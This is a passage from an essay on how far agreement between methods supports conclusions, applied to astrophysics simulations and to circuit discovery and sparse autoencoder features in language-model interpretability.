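An invented example shows how much a shared flaw matters. Suppose researchers use three methods to look for a feature. Each method has a 10% chance of showing the feature if it is absent, and there is a 90% chance that all three show it if it is real. In this case, all three show it.

If their errors are independent, the chance of this happening without a real feature is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The agreement then favours a real feature by

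0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900 to 1

Now add a 5% chance that the methods share a flaw that makes all of them show the feature when it is absent. The chance of false agreement becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, and the ratio falls to

0.9 ÷ 0.051 ≈ 18 to 1

Someone who began with odds of 10 to 1 against the feature would end at 90 to 1 in favour if the errors were independent, but at less than 2 to 1 in favour after allowing for the possible flaw.

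Adding more methods with the same flaw barely helps. The table holds the chance that all the methods show a real feature at 90%, which is generous when there are many methods.

| Methods that agree | Odds with independent errors | Odds with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 2 | 90 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| 3 | 900 to 1 | 17.7 to 1 |
| 4 | 9,000 to 1 | 18.0 to 1 |
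| 10 | 9 billion to 1 | 18.0 to 1 |

A fourth method that can't have the flaw is far more useful. It has only a 10% chance of agreeing with the other three when the flaw has led them to the same wrong result, so the chance of false agreement drops to about 0.0051 and the ratio rises to about 177 to 1.

Researchers can also test for the flaw directly by running the three methods on a case they know lacks the feature. If this test would expose the flaw 80% of the time and the methods pass, the chance that they have the flaw falls from 5% to about 1%, and the ratio rises from 18:1 to about 79:1. One good test on a null model is therefore more useful than any number of extra methods with the same flaw. The 5% is invented, though, and in real research it is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate.

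### Dark matter simulations and the BICEP2 dust

Gueguen describes two cases in which agreement misled astrophysicists. Both involve computer simulations of haloes, the large clumps of dark matter that surround galaxies. A computer can't track every particle of dark matter, so the simulations use far fewer, much heavier bodies. When two of these bodies pass close to each other, gravity can fling them apart in a way that wouldn't happen to real dark matter particles. Programmers therefore weaken gravity at short distances, a technique called softening. To check a result, they vary the number of bodies and the amount of softening and see whether the result changes.

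In the first case, Frank van den Bosch and Go Ogiya simulated a small halo orbiting inside a larger one. With settings that followed the usual guidelines, the small halo broke up completely within 5 to 8 billion years on average, and adding more bodies hardly changed this. With many bodies and much less softening, the results also converged, but a large part of the halo remained after 13 billion years. The two results contradict each other even though both passed the usual check.

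The second case concerns the cusp, a steep rise in density towards the centre of a simulated halo. Anton Baushev and colleagues simulated an isolated halo that, in theory, should have stayed the same. Its density did, but the energies of the individual bodies, which should also have stayed constant, changed significantly. Artificial collisions were pushing some bodies inwards and others outwards, and the two streams cancelled out. Numerical errors had therefore produced the stability that made the cusp look trustworthy.

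Doboszewski and Elder reply that these results were not robust enough, because they held for only some of the possible settings. That is a fair answer to the first case, where a wider survey revealed the contradiction, although Gueguen points out that researchers couldn't tell from agreement alone which result was right. It doesn't answer the second case, because the errors kept the cusp stable. Baushev and colleagues found the problem by simulating a halo whose correct behaviour they already knew, much as the EHT did with synthetic data.

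The cusp may still be real. Ondaro-Mallea, Angulo and colleagues developed a different simulation method that avoids artificial clumps of matter and found that a cusp still forms quickly in the first generation of haloes. This is better evidence than another simulation of the older kind. But artificial clumps are a different problem from the artificial collisions that Baushev's team identified, so the result doesn't settle whether the cusp is real.

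BICEP2's mistaken claim to have detected gravitational waves is a case of too little variation. The team had found a pattern in the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Gravitational waves can produce this pattern, but so can dust and the bending of light by galaxies, so the team had to estimate those contributions and subtract them. Its dust model was inadequate, and dust could account for the whole signal the team had attributed to gravitational waves. Data from the Planck satellite exposed the error in the same year as the claim.

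Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the claim was not robust to changes in the dust model. But trying other models would have helped only if at least one of them had contained enough dust. If they had all underestimated the dust, they would have given the same wrong answer, and new measurements would still have been necessary.

### Applying the argument to explanations of AI models

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply Levins's idea to explanations of AI models, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly influenced the model's output. There is usually no known correct explanation to compare these with, so Schuster and Boge propose agreement as a necessary condition for trust.

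Their first criterion concerns agreement between methods. Let X(f) be one method's explanation of a network f, and let Y(f) be another method's explanation, translated into the same form. If d measures the difference between two explanations, then the two methods should satisfy

d(X(f), Y(f)) < ε

where ε is a tolerance that depends on the context. For two sufficiently different networks f and g, the difference between X(f) and Y(g) should be larger than some threshold. This second requirement is a form of discriminant validation, and it rules out methods that agree whatever the network.

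Schuster and Boge also require each method to be consistent on its own before anyone compares it with others. It should give similar explanations for similar networks and different explanations for different ones. Existing methods often fail this test. In one experiment they cite, most of the saliency methods tested gave very similar maps for trained networks and for networks with random parameters. In another, adding a constant to the input changed several kinds of saliency map even though the network's prediction stayed the same. Other studies found that LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for estimating how much each input feature matters, rarely agreed.

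These failures are good reasons to distrust the methods, but passing the criteria would be weaker evidence in their favour. Schuster and Boge ran no new experiments, and they leave it to future studies, using cases where the correct explanation is known, to measure how strongly passing their criteria correlates with being correct. The worked example above suggests that the correlation will depend heavily on how often the methods share a flaw.

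The criteria also require a way to measure how different two networks are. Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing the networks' outputs will usually be enough, though they accept that some cases may need a measure that accounts for architecture. Comparing outputs works poorly for circuits, because two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal mechanisms. A method that correctly gave them different explanations would then fail the test. A better measure would have to compare the mechanisms, which are what the researchers are trying to discover.

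## Varying the analysis in circuit discovery

Researchers can test a circuit the way the EHT tested its ring, by changing the analysis settings and seeing what stays the same. Results from very small networks are a reason to expect that some circuits will fail this test. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on Boolean functions, which take a few true-or-false inputs and return true or false. The networks were so small that a computer could list and check every candidate explanation, and this search found 85 error-free circuits in a single network.

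Even a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation of what its parts compute. The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for parts of the network that behave like it. Several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm matched different parts of it. The search covered every candidate, so the ambiguity can't come from an incomplete search.

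Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, so they use a fast, approximate search. If many circuits would pass their tests, the one they find may depend on the search settings.

### How edge attribution patching finds a circuit

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is among the most widely used of these searches. It is often tested on indirect object identification (IOI), in which the network reads a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to" and should continue with "Anna". The score M can be the gap between the network's scores for "Anna" and "Tom". The researcher also writes a corrupted sentence that no longer indicates which of the two names should come next, for example by changing the second "Tom" to "Mark".

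An edge is a connection through which one component's output becomes part of another's input. To find out whether an edge matters, a researcher can run the network on the original sentence but send the activation from the corrupted sentence along that one edge:

effect(e) = M(original run with edge e corrupted) − M(original run)

A large drop means the edge matters. But measuring every edge this way takes a lot of computation. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), each edge needs two runs per prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 100 prompts would need about 6.5 million runs.

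EAP estimates the effect instead:

estimate(e) = (a_corrupted − a_original) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the activation that the edge carries, and the gradient ∂M/∂a is the rate at which M changes as a changes. Estimating the effect of every edge takes only one run on each sentence and one backward pass, which calculates all the gradients together. The researcher then averages the estimates over many prompts, ranks the edges, keeps the highest-ranked ones and checks how well they work with everything else ablated.

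The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant between the original activation and the corrupted one, so it can be badly wrong when the gradient changes. Suppose an edge carries the value 3 on the original sentence and 0 on the corrupted one, and that M is twice this value when the value is below 2 and stays at 4 above that. Changing 3 to 0 lowers M from 4 to 0, so the true effect is −4. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect and ranks the edge near the bottom.

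A later version called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In this example the gradient is 0 for the first third and 2 for the rest. The average is 4/3, and −3 × 4/3 gives the correct −4. In a real network many activations change together along the way, so EAP-IG is still an approximation.

Even exact measurements vary from one prompt to the next. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. This variation matters most at the cutoff, where two edges may have nearly equal scores and a slightly different set of prompts can change which one is included in the circuit.

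The researcher has to make several other choices. The table lists the seven that Mahale varied and the number of options for each.

| Choice | What the researcher decides | Options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery objective | Which measure of the output to use when scoring edges | 7 |
| Ablation | What replaces an activation | 7 |
| Corrupted input | How to alter the original sentence | 4 |
| Evaluation metric | How to judge the finished circuit | 4 |
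| Size threshold | How well a circuit must do on that metric, which determines its size | 3 |
| Prompt variant | Which version of the prompts to use | 2 |
| Seed | Which prompts to sample | 5 |

### A survey of 15,840 specifications

In psychology, Steegen and colleagues proposed a method for this situation in 2016, called multiverse analysis. Researchers analyse a dataset in every reasonable way, instead of choosing one, and report the whole range of results. For example, if they have to decide whether to drop slow responders, combine two age groups and adjust for income, they have eight possible analyses and report all eight. This makes it harder to quietly pick an analysis because it gives the result they wanted. The EHT's parameter surveys were very similar.

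Mahale ran a multiverse analysis of the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main run. The plan contained 18,480 specifications, but one of the seven discovery objectives crashed on this task, which left 15,840. For 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold on the chosen metric. The other 7,561 produced a result.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement gives the layers that dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two randomly chosen specifications produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of specifications, and the next most common, a sparse circuit in the late layers,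 came from 28.5%.

Ignoring size, 47.9% of the specifications pointed to early layers, 43.6% to late layers and 8.5% to middle layers. The chance that two of them point to different layers is therefore

1 − (0.479² + 0.436² + 0.085²) ≈ 0.57

This is a serious disagreement. A regulator who asked two competent analysts where GPT-2 small solves the task could easily get opposite answers.

The circuits also had a median Jaccard overlap of only 4%, but this mostly reflects their different sizes, so Mahale goes too far in calling them almost disjoint. A circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of only 0.1% with it. About a third of the 7,561 circuits had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Based on the published counts for each size, the median would be only 5% even if every smaller circuit lay inside every larger one. The mean is more informative. It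 was 14%, while these sizes would allow at most 29%, so the circuits do differ substantially.

Mahale recognised that size distorts several of the results and added controls.

| Comparison | Pairs that disagree |
| --- | --- |
| All specifications | 73.2% |
| Only pairs with the same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Size left out, and only pairs of equal size | 27.1% |

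The metric mattered more than any other single choice. Fixing any one of the others reduced the disagreement by at most about three percentage points. A standards body that looked only at circuit size would standardise the wrong choice, because the combination of ablation and corrupted input accounted for 79% of the variation in size (on a logarithmic scale), while the metric accounted for less than 1%.

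The 27.1% could be chance disagreement between nearly arbitrary sets of edges, so Mahale also generated random circuits of the same sizes. Among pairs of equal size, the extracted circuits gave different statements 27.5% of the time and the random ones 42.3%. The extraction therefore picks up something real about the network. But the comparison varies greatly with circuit size.

| Edges in the circuit | Extracted circuits: pairs that disagree | Random circuits: pairs that disagree |
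| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

A random set of 1,000 edges touches all 156 of the network's heads and MLP blocks, so it always produces the same statement. Extracted circuits with 5,000 or more edges also agree perfectly, but this doesn't count in their favor because random circuits of that size do too. Similarly, agreement among three imaging methods would not be evidence of a ring if all three produced a ring from any data. Excluding these large circuits raises the disagreement between extracted circuits of equal size from about 27% to about 45%.

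### Why the figure is not comparable with the EHT's

The 73.2% and the agreement among the EHT's images describe different kinds of set, so comparing them does not show that circuits are much less robust than the ring. The EHT's Top Sets contain only the 3 to 5% of specifications that passed both a test of fit and a test on known sources. Mahale's threshold rule is roughly like the test of fit, but no specification had to recover a known answer first. A fairer comparison would be with all 37,500 of the eht-imaging specifications, including those the collaboration rejected. Adding a test on known answers to circuit discovery would require something like a network with a built-in circuit.

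The threshold rule also accepted circuits much more often under some metrics than others. One of the four metrics, comprehensiveness, measures how much of the behaviour is lost when the circuit is removed. Of the specifications that used it, 99.7% found an acceptable circuit, compared with 22% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the final set instead of the planned quarter.

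These metrics measure different things. Ten edges can be necessary for a behaviour but far too few to produce it. Some of the disagreement between metrics is therefore legitimate, and a researcher could remove it by stating whether the circuit is meant to be necessary for the behaviour or sufficient to produce it. The 59.4% that remains when the metric is fixed is harder to excuse.

Mahale tested one model on one task and draws no conclusion about larger models. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m, which has a different architecture, but had not yet run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The survey also covered only the options in one software library, so adding other defensible methods could change the figure.

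### The same problem in other models

The variance study by Méloux and colleagues, first released in October 2025, covers three tasks and newer models. In one experiment, they extracted circuits from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven different settings and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven, which they call the median circuit. The lowest overlap was 0.086 on a task where the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, and 0.071 on IOI.

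These circuits were very small. The 0.086 comes from circuits of 10 and 28 edges that share three, and the 0.071 from circuits of 9 and 6 edges that share one. One more shared edge would have roughly doubled the second figure, so the overlaps are low but not precisely measured.

In the third task, the model has to choose a verb that matches a singular or plural noun. Agreement between settings was strongest on this task, with all seven overlapping with the median circuit by at least 0.53. But the circuits gave a different output from the full model on about three-quarters of the prompts. Settings can agree fairly well on a circuit that does not work, so the circuit also has to be checked against the model's behaviour.

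Méloux and colleagues also kept the settings fixed and varied the data. They resampled the prompts 100 times, repeating some and leaving out others, and extracted a circuit each time. Two such circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average across all models and tasks. The overlap was about 0.8 when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable.

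Some structure did survive. Varying several settings at once in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits for the year task, and only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Seven edges were in more than 80% of the circuits. The circuits therefore consistently excluded most edges and usually included a very small core, but varied in most of the rest. It would be reasonable to make a claim about those seven edges and say much less about the others.

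The researchers warn that instability doesn't prove that a network has several valid circuits. Some of it may come from too few prompts or from errors in approximate methods, and better methods could reduce those errors.

### Agreement that carries little information

A circuit can also be very stable without explaining much about the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models at two levels of detail. The coarser circuits are made up of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and the finer ones of the individual neurons inside those blocks, which are hundreds of times more numerous.

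For each task, the researchers extracted a circuit for each prompt, then built a task circuit from the parts that appeared in at least half of those circuits. With EAP-IG, the task circuit typically covered 89% of a single prompt's circuit at the coarser level but only 4% at the neuron level. By this measure, the coarse circuits are far more robust.

But the coarse circuits were not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own coarse circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The difference was 29.4 points for neuron circuits. Changing the extraction method also altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The coarse circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the circuits that two methods extracted for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

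Li and Subramani suggest, less pessimistically, that models may reuse general-purpose parts for many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. If these blocks do work that every task needs, the method correctly included them each time. But a circuit made mostly of such parts doesn't explain how the model does addition in particular.

Sheng and Fu (2026) describe a more mundane source of agreement in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs, then checked whether an ordinary network and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero used the same attention heads. The top ten heads in each circuit had an overlap of 0.67.

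Many heads had equal scores, though, and the software broke ties by head number, which favoured the same low-numbered heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, even though the networks and the extracted circuits had not changed.

They also compared groups of connections. The overlap between the two networks was 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected from random groups chosen with the same scores. Repeated extractions from a single network overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, which looks high, but the random baseline for the sparse network was already 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap is very hard to interpret without such a baseline.

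Other findings were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked three training methods by the relative size of the resulting circuits, and the ranking stayed the same under different extraction choices. When they removed the components that appeared only in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules, the sparse network's accuracy on those proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while its accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. The extra components therefore matter for combining rules, even though the exact list of them may not be stable.

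### One computation or several?

Two circuits for the same behaviour that share few edges might carry out different computations, or they might be partial descriptions of the same one. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue for the second interpretation in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Mahale cites their work as the strongest objection to the multiverse study and replies that the study's circuits are functionally uncorrelated.

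Makou and colleagues kept the extraction method, ACDC, fixed and varied only the inputs. They used a copying task on five Pythia models. Given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D. Some sequences contained common words and others rare ones. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the model's output, and it produced 75 circuits. In all but the smallest model, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on the kind of words used to extract it. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero.

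Circuits for words of different frequency overlapped by 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. Repeated extractions with words of the same frequency overlapped by only about 0.01 to 0.03 more, so the differences between circuits are little evidence that the models process rare and common words differently.

The researchers then tested what the differing edges do. They started with the edges that all the conditions shared and added the edges specific to one condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that condition's own words and by 0.733 on the others:

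transfer efficiency = 0.733 ÷ 0.756 ≈ 0.97

Edges that seemed specialised for rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones. In a second test, the researchers took the activation at the final position from a run with one kind of word and inserted it into a run with another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time.

To check that these tests could also detect circuits that are not interchangeable, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to use a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two tasks relied on different components. Edges specific to one task gave no benefit on the other in these models, with a transfer efficiency of −0.06. This is good discriminant validation, although real language models may not separate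 their mechanisms so neatly.

Mahale's evidence is of a different kind. It concerns whether two circuits get the same individual prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but some agreement is expected by chance. If two circuits are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

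A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015.

That seems to contradict Makou and colleagues, but their circuits also had low kappas. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of examples. Yet kappa was only 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different word frequencies and near zero for circuits from the same frequency. By Mahale's standard, these circuits would also be close to functionally uncorrelated, even though they passed the transfer and swapping tests.

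A low kappa does not prove that the mechanisms are different, for at least two reasons. First, an accurate circuit makes few errors, and these errors may fall on borderline prompts where a small disturbance can change the answer. Second, two versions of the same mechanism, each missing different minor edges, could easily fail on different prompts.

Kappa is also meaningful only if both circuits are run on the same prompts. In the copying study, each repeated extraction had its own test set, which may explain the near-zero kappa for circuits from the same word frequency. In the multiverse study, the seed determined which prompts were sampled, and Mahale does not say whether all the circuits shared one test set. If each circuit was scored on its own seed's prompts, about four in five pairs compared answers to different prompts, and their kappa would be near zero whatever the circuits computed.

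Many of the circuits in the multiverse study may also not perform the task at all. Their accuracy ranged from 51 to 95% and rose with size, and a third of them had the smallest size. If a correct answer means preferring the right name to the wrong one, 51% is little better than guessing. Two circuits that guess will have uncorrelated errors, which isn't evidence that the network has two mechanisms. Guessing can't be the whole explanation for the low kappa, though, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest and most accurate circuits.

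Both main findings can therefore be true. Makou and colleagues show that circuits with different edges can implement the same computation, at least when the same method extracts them all and they reproduce most of the behaviour. Mahale shows that defensible changes to the method can reverse the statement an analyst would report. Such reversals would be a problem for regulators even if every circuit turned out to be a fragment of one mechanism.

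The claim that the multiverse circuits reflect different computations needs a stronger test. Researchers could discard the circuits that fail to reproduce the network's behaviour, score the rest on the same prompts, and then apply the transfer test to pairs that place the behaviour in different layers. If edges found only in the earlier-layer circuit improved the later-layer circuit no more than random edges did, that would be evidence of separate mechanisms. If they helped about as much as the later-layer circuit's own edges, the difference in layers would mostly reflect which part of a shared mechanism each specification had kept.

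## Varying the assumptions behind learned features

Circuits consist of parts that a network already has, such as attention heads, but the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are created by training the SAE. They therefore depend on the training choices as well as on the network. Researchers can change those choices one at a time and check which claims about the network still hold.

### The same kind of objective as RML

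An SAE gets from an activation x to its rebuilt version x̂ in two steps:

h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets most of the feature strengths h to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space, and researchers call the full set of features a dictionary. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(h)

where S is larger when h is less sparse. This is the general form that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give, leaving out an extra term that some variants use to revive inactive features. The RML objective has the same form, except that it subtracts its regularisers because they are higher for preferred images, while S is higher for unwanted descriptions.

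The ambiguity has a different source in SAEs. RML's pixels are fixed in advance, while SAE training learns the dictionary as well as the strengths. The dictionary usually has many more features than x has numbers, so there are many ways to write the same activation.

The three main variants have different rules for sparsity. With L1, S is the sum of the strengths. Take a feature at right angles to all the others, and let c be its best-fitting strength without a penalty. Minimising (c − h)² + λh gives h = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. L1 therefore removes weak features and shrinks strong ones. TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. JumpReLU keeps every strength above a threshold that it learns for each feature, and its penalty counts the active features. The table applies these rules to four features whose unpenalised strengths are 10, 3, 2.9 and 0.5. The last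 column follows *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025).

| Variant | Resulting strengths | Implied layout of concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1, λ = 2 | 9, 2, 1.9, 0 | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK, k = 2 | 10, 3, 0, 0 | Concepts lie at different angles, and each needs the same number of features |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 10, 3, 2.9, 0 | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |

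TopK drops the third feature completely, although it is almost as strong as the second. A small disturbance could reverse which of the two is kept. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested five pairs of public TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers. Removing one feature in the first layer changed which features the second SAE selected in 74 to 89% of cases. Li also mapped how features affect one another and transferred these maps between SAEs with different random seeds. The parts of the maps that were lost in transfer involved features just below the cutoff, so some of the disagreement between seeds comes from the selection rule.

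Hindupur and colleagues tested the implied layouts on artificial data. In one experiment, the concepts were clusters of points in a plane, and a straight line could separate only some of them from the rest. They measured how well single features picked out each concept using the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The L1 and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a concept that a line could separate and no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In another experiment, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k was larger than the concept's dimension.

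They also built a new SAE, SpaDE, which measures an activation's distance from a set of learned points. It scored 1 on both concepts in the plane. But they designed SpaDE for the same properties they had put into the data, so this is like testing TSV on smooth clouds of gas. SpaDE's features were also the most specific to single image classes in a real vision model, which is better evidence. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from methods that treat them as points. Nobody knows which layout is more common in language models, so the choice of variant remains an assumption.

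### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on an MLP block of the small language model Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. The two SAEs differed only in their random starting weights.

The features of an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature with one in the other dictionary. The algorithm chooses the pairs that maximize the average cosine similarity. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

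By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so shared features can still differ quite a lot. But the overlap is far above chance. Pythia 160M's activations have 768 dimensions, and in that space a random direction's best match among 32,768 other random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15.

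Many of the unshared features seem meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. (A plausible description doesn't prove that a feature is real, since SAEs trained on random networks also produce features with plausible descriptions.) Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Cirillo and colleagues warn that an SAE may not contain the concept a researcher is looking for. Failing to find a feature in one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

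Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a feature with a similar decoder direction, again using a cosine threshold of 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also tried other SAE variants on the same layer. The table compares SAEs with about the same number of active features.

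| Variant | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 features are the most repeatable, as Paulo and Belrose also found, but they fit the activations worst. A strong preference can make every run give the same wrong answer.

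Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in the main TopK setup, but the share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues removed unstable features in one test and stable features in another. They removed four times as many unstable features because those switch on less often, yet this did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Many of the unstable features responded to punctuation or pieces of words.

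### Changing the dictionary size

Leask and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had a decoder cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smallest. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so they contained information it had missed. A larger SAE can therefore add information, whereas more pixels in a telescope image can't add detail beyond the array's resolution.

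Larger dictionaries also combine old features into new ones. Suppose a network represents a blue square as the sum of two directions at right angles, one for blue and one for square, each with strength 1. A dictionary with separate features for colours and shapes fits this perfectly, and its L1 penalty is

λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

A dictionary with a single "blue square" feature also fits perfectly. Its direction lies halfway between the other two and its strength is √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. This is 29% lower than the penalty for two separate features, even though the network in this example uses the two simple ones. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can represent every combination using six features, while a larger one has room for a separate feature for each of the nine combinations, which would lower the penalty.

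Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real SAE by training a second SAE on its 49,152 feature directions. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. It explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so many of the first SAE's features may be more than combinations. But whether GPT-2 has "an Einstein feature" depends partly on the size of the SAE, so a claim about how many features a network has would be very hard to defend.

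### The same feature found by another method

Retraining an SAE with a new seed leaves most of its assumptions in place, while training a transcoder instead changes more of them. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input through a few active features, so it describes what the block does instead of a single activation. Researchers disagree about whether transcoders or SAEs are better. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that transcoders matched or beat SAEs in published tests on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, but did worse on Gemma 2 2B.

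In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with the MLP block's own neurons, which need no extra training. Many transcoder features were close copies of single neurons, especially in later layers. These features were also the most likely to reappear when training was repeated with a new seed. In Gemma 3 4B, two transcoders with about 32,000 features each shared 9,800, and 7,600 of those were near-copies of neurons.

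Two earlier findings held up under this comparison. In the first, other researchers had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track a character's position in a line of text, which helps the model decide where to break the line. Shabalin and Piotrowski found similar features in Gemma 3 4B, and seven of the eight clearest ones followed the response of a single neuron. In the second, researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP block. Three transcoders contained features matching these neurons, and removing the features' contributions cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

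This is good evidence that the features are not artifacts of transcoder training, because the neurons existed before the transcoder was trained. It is weaker evidence that the account of addition is complete, because both methods were applied to the same MLP block and would miss a mechanism elsewhere in the network.

The transcoder features that didn't match a neuron are less reassuring. In a TopK transcoder, they had stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine of 0.48. Most active features in a JumpReLU transcoder had moved much further, so how far features move depends on the training method.

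### Different features, same conclusion

Two dictionaries can have no matching features and still describe the same thing. Let dictionary A have three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Let dictionary B have the features

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

These also have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The highest cosine between any feature in A and any in B is ⅔, so the match rate under the 0.7 rule is zero. But both dictionaries reconstruct the activation (3, 3, 3) perfectly, each using all three features at strength 3, so the L1 penalty is the same. Removing all three features has the same effect in either dictionary. A claim that the network needs the information in this space would therefore hold with either dictionary, but a claim about one feature in A might not.

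Something like this seems to happen in real SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs lie in largely the same subspace, even though their individual directions differ. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. So crowding is enough to cause instability, though some unstable features in real networks may have other causes.

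A researcher could therefore make a claim about the subspace instead of the individual features. Weakening the conclusion in this way makes it more secure but harder to interpret. People use SAEs because single features are easier to understand than a subspace with many dimensions.

The amount of training data can also affect which features an SAE learns much more than how useful they are. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million, using Gemma 2 2B and the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies its limit to a whole batch of inputs.

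| Training tokens | BatchTopK features matching the 500-million-token SAE | L1 features matching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

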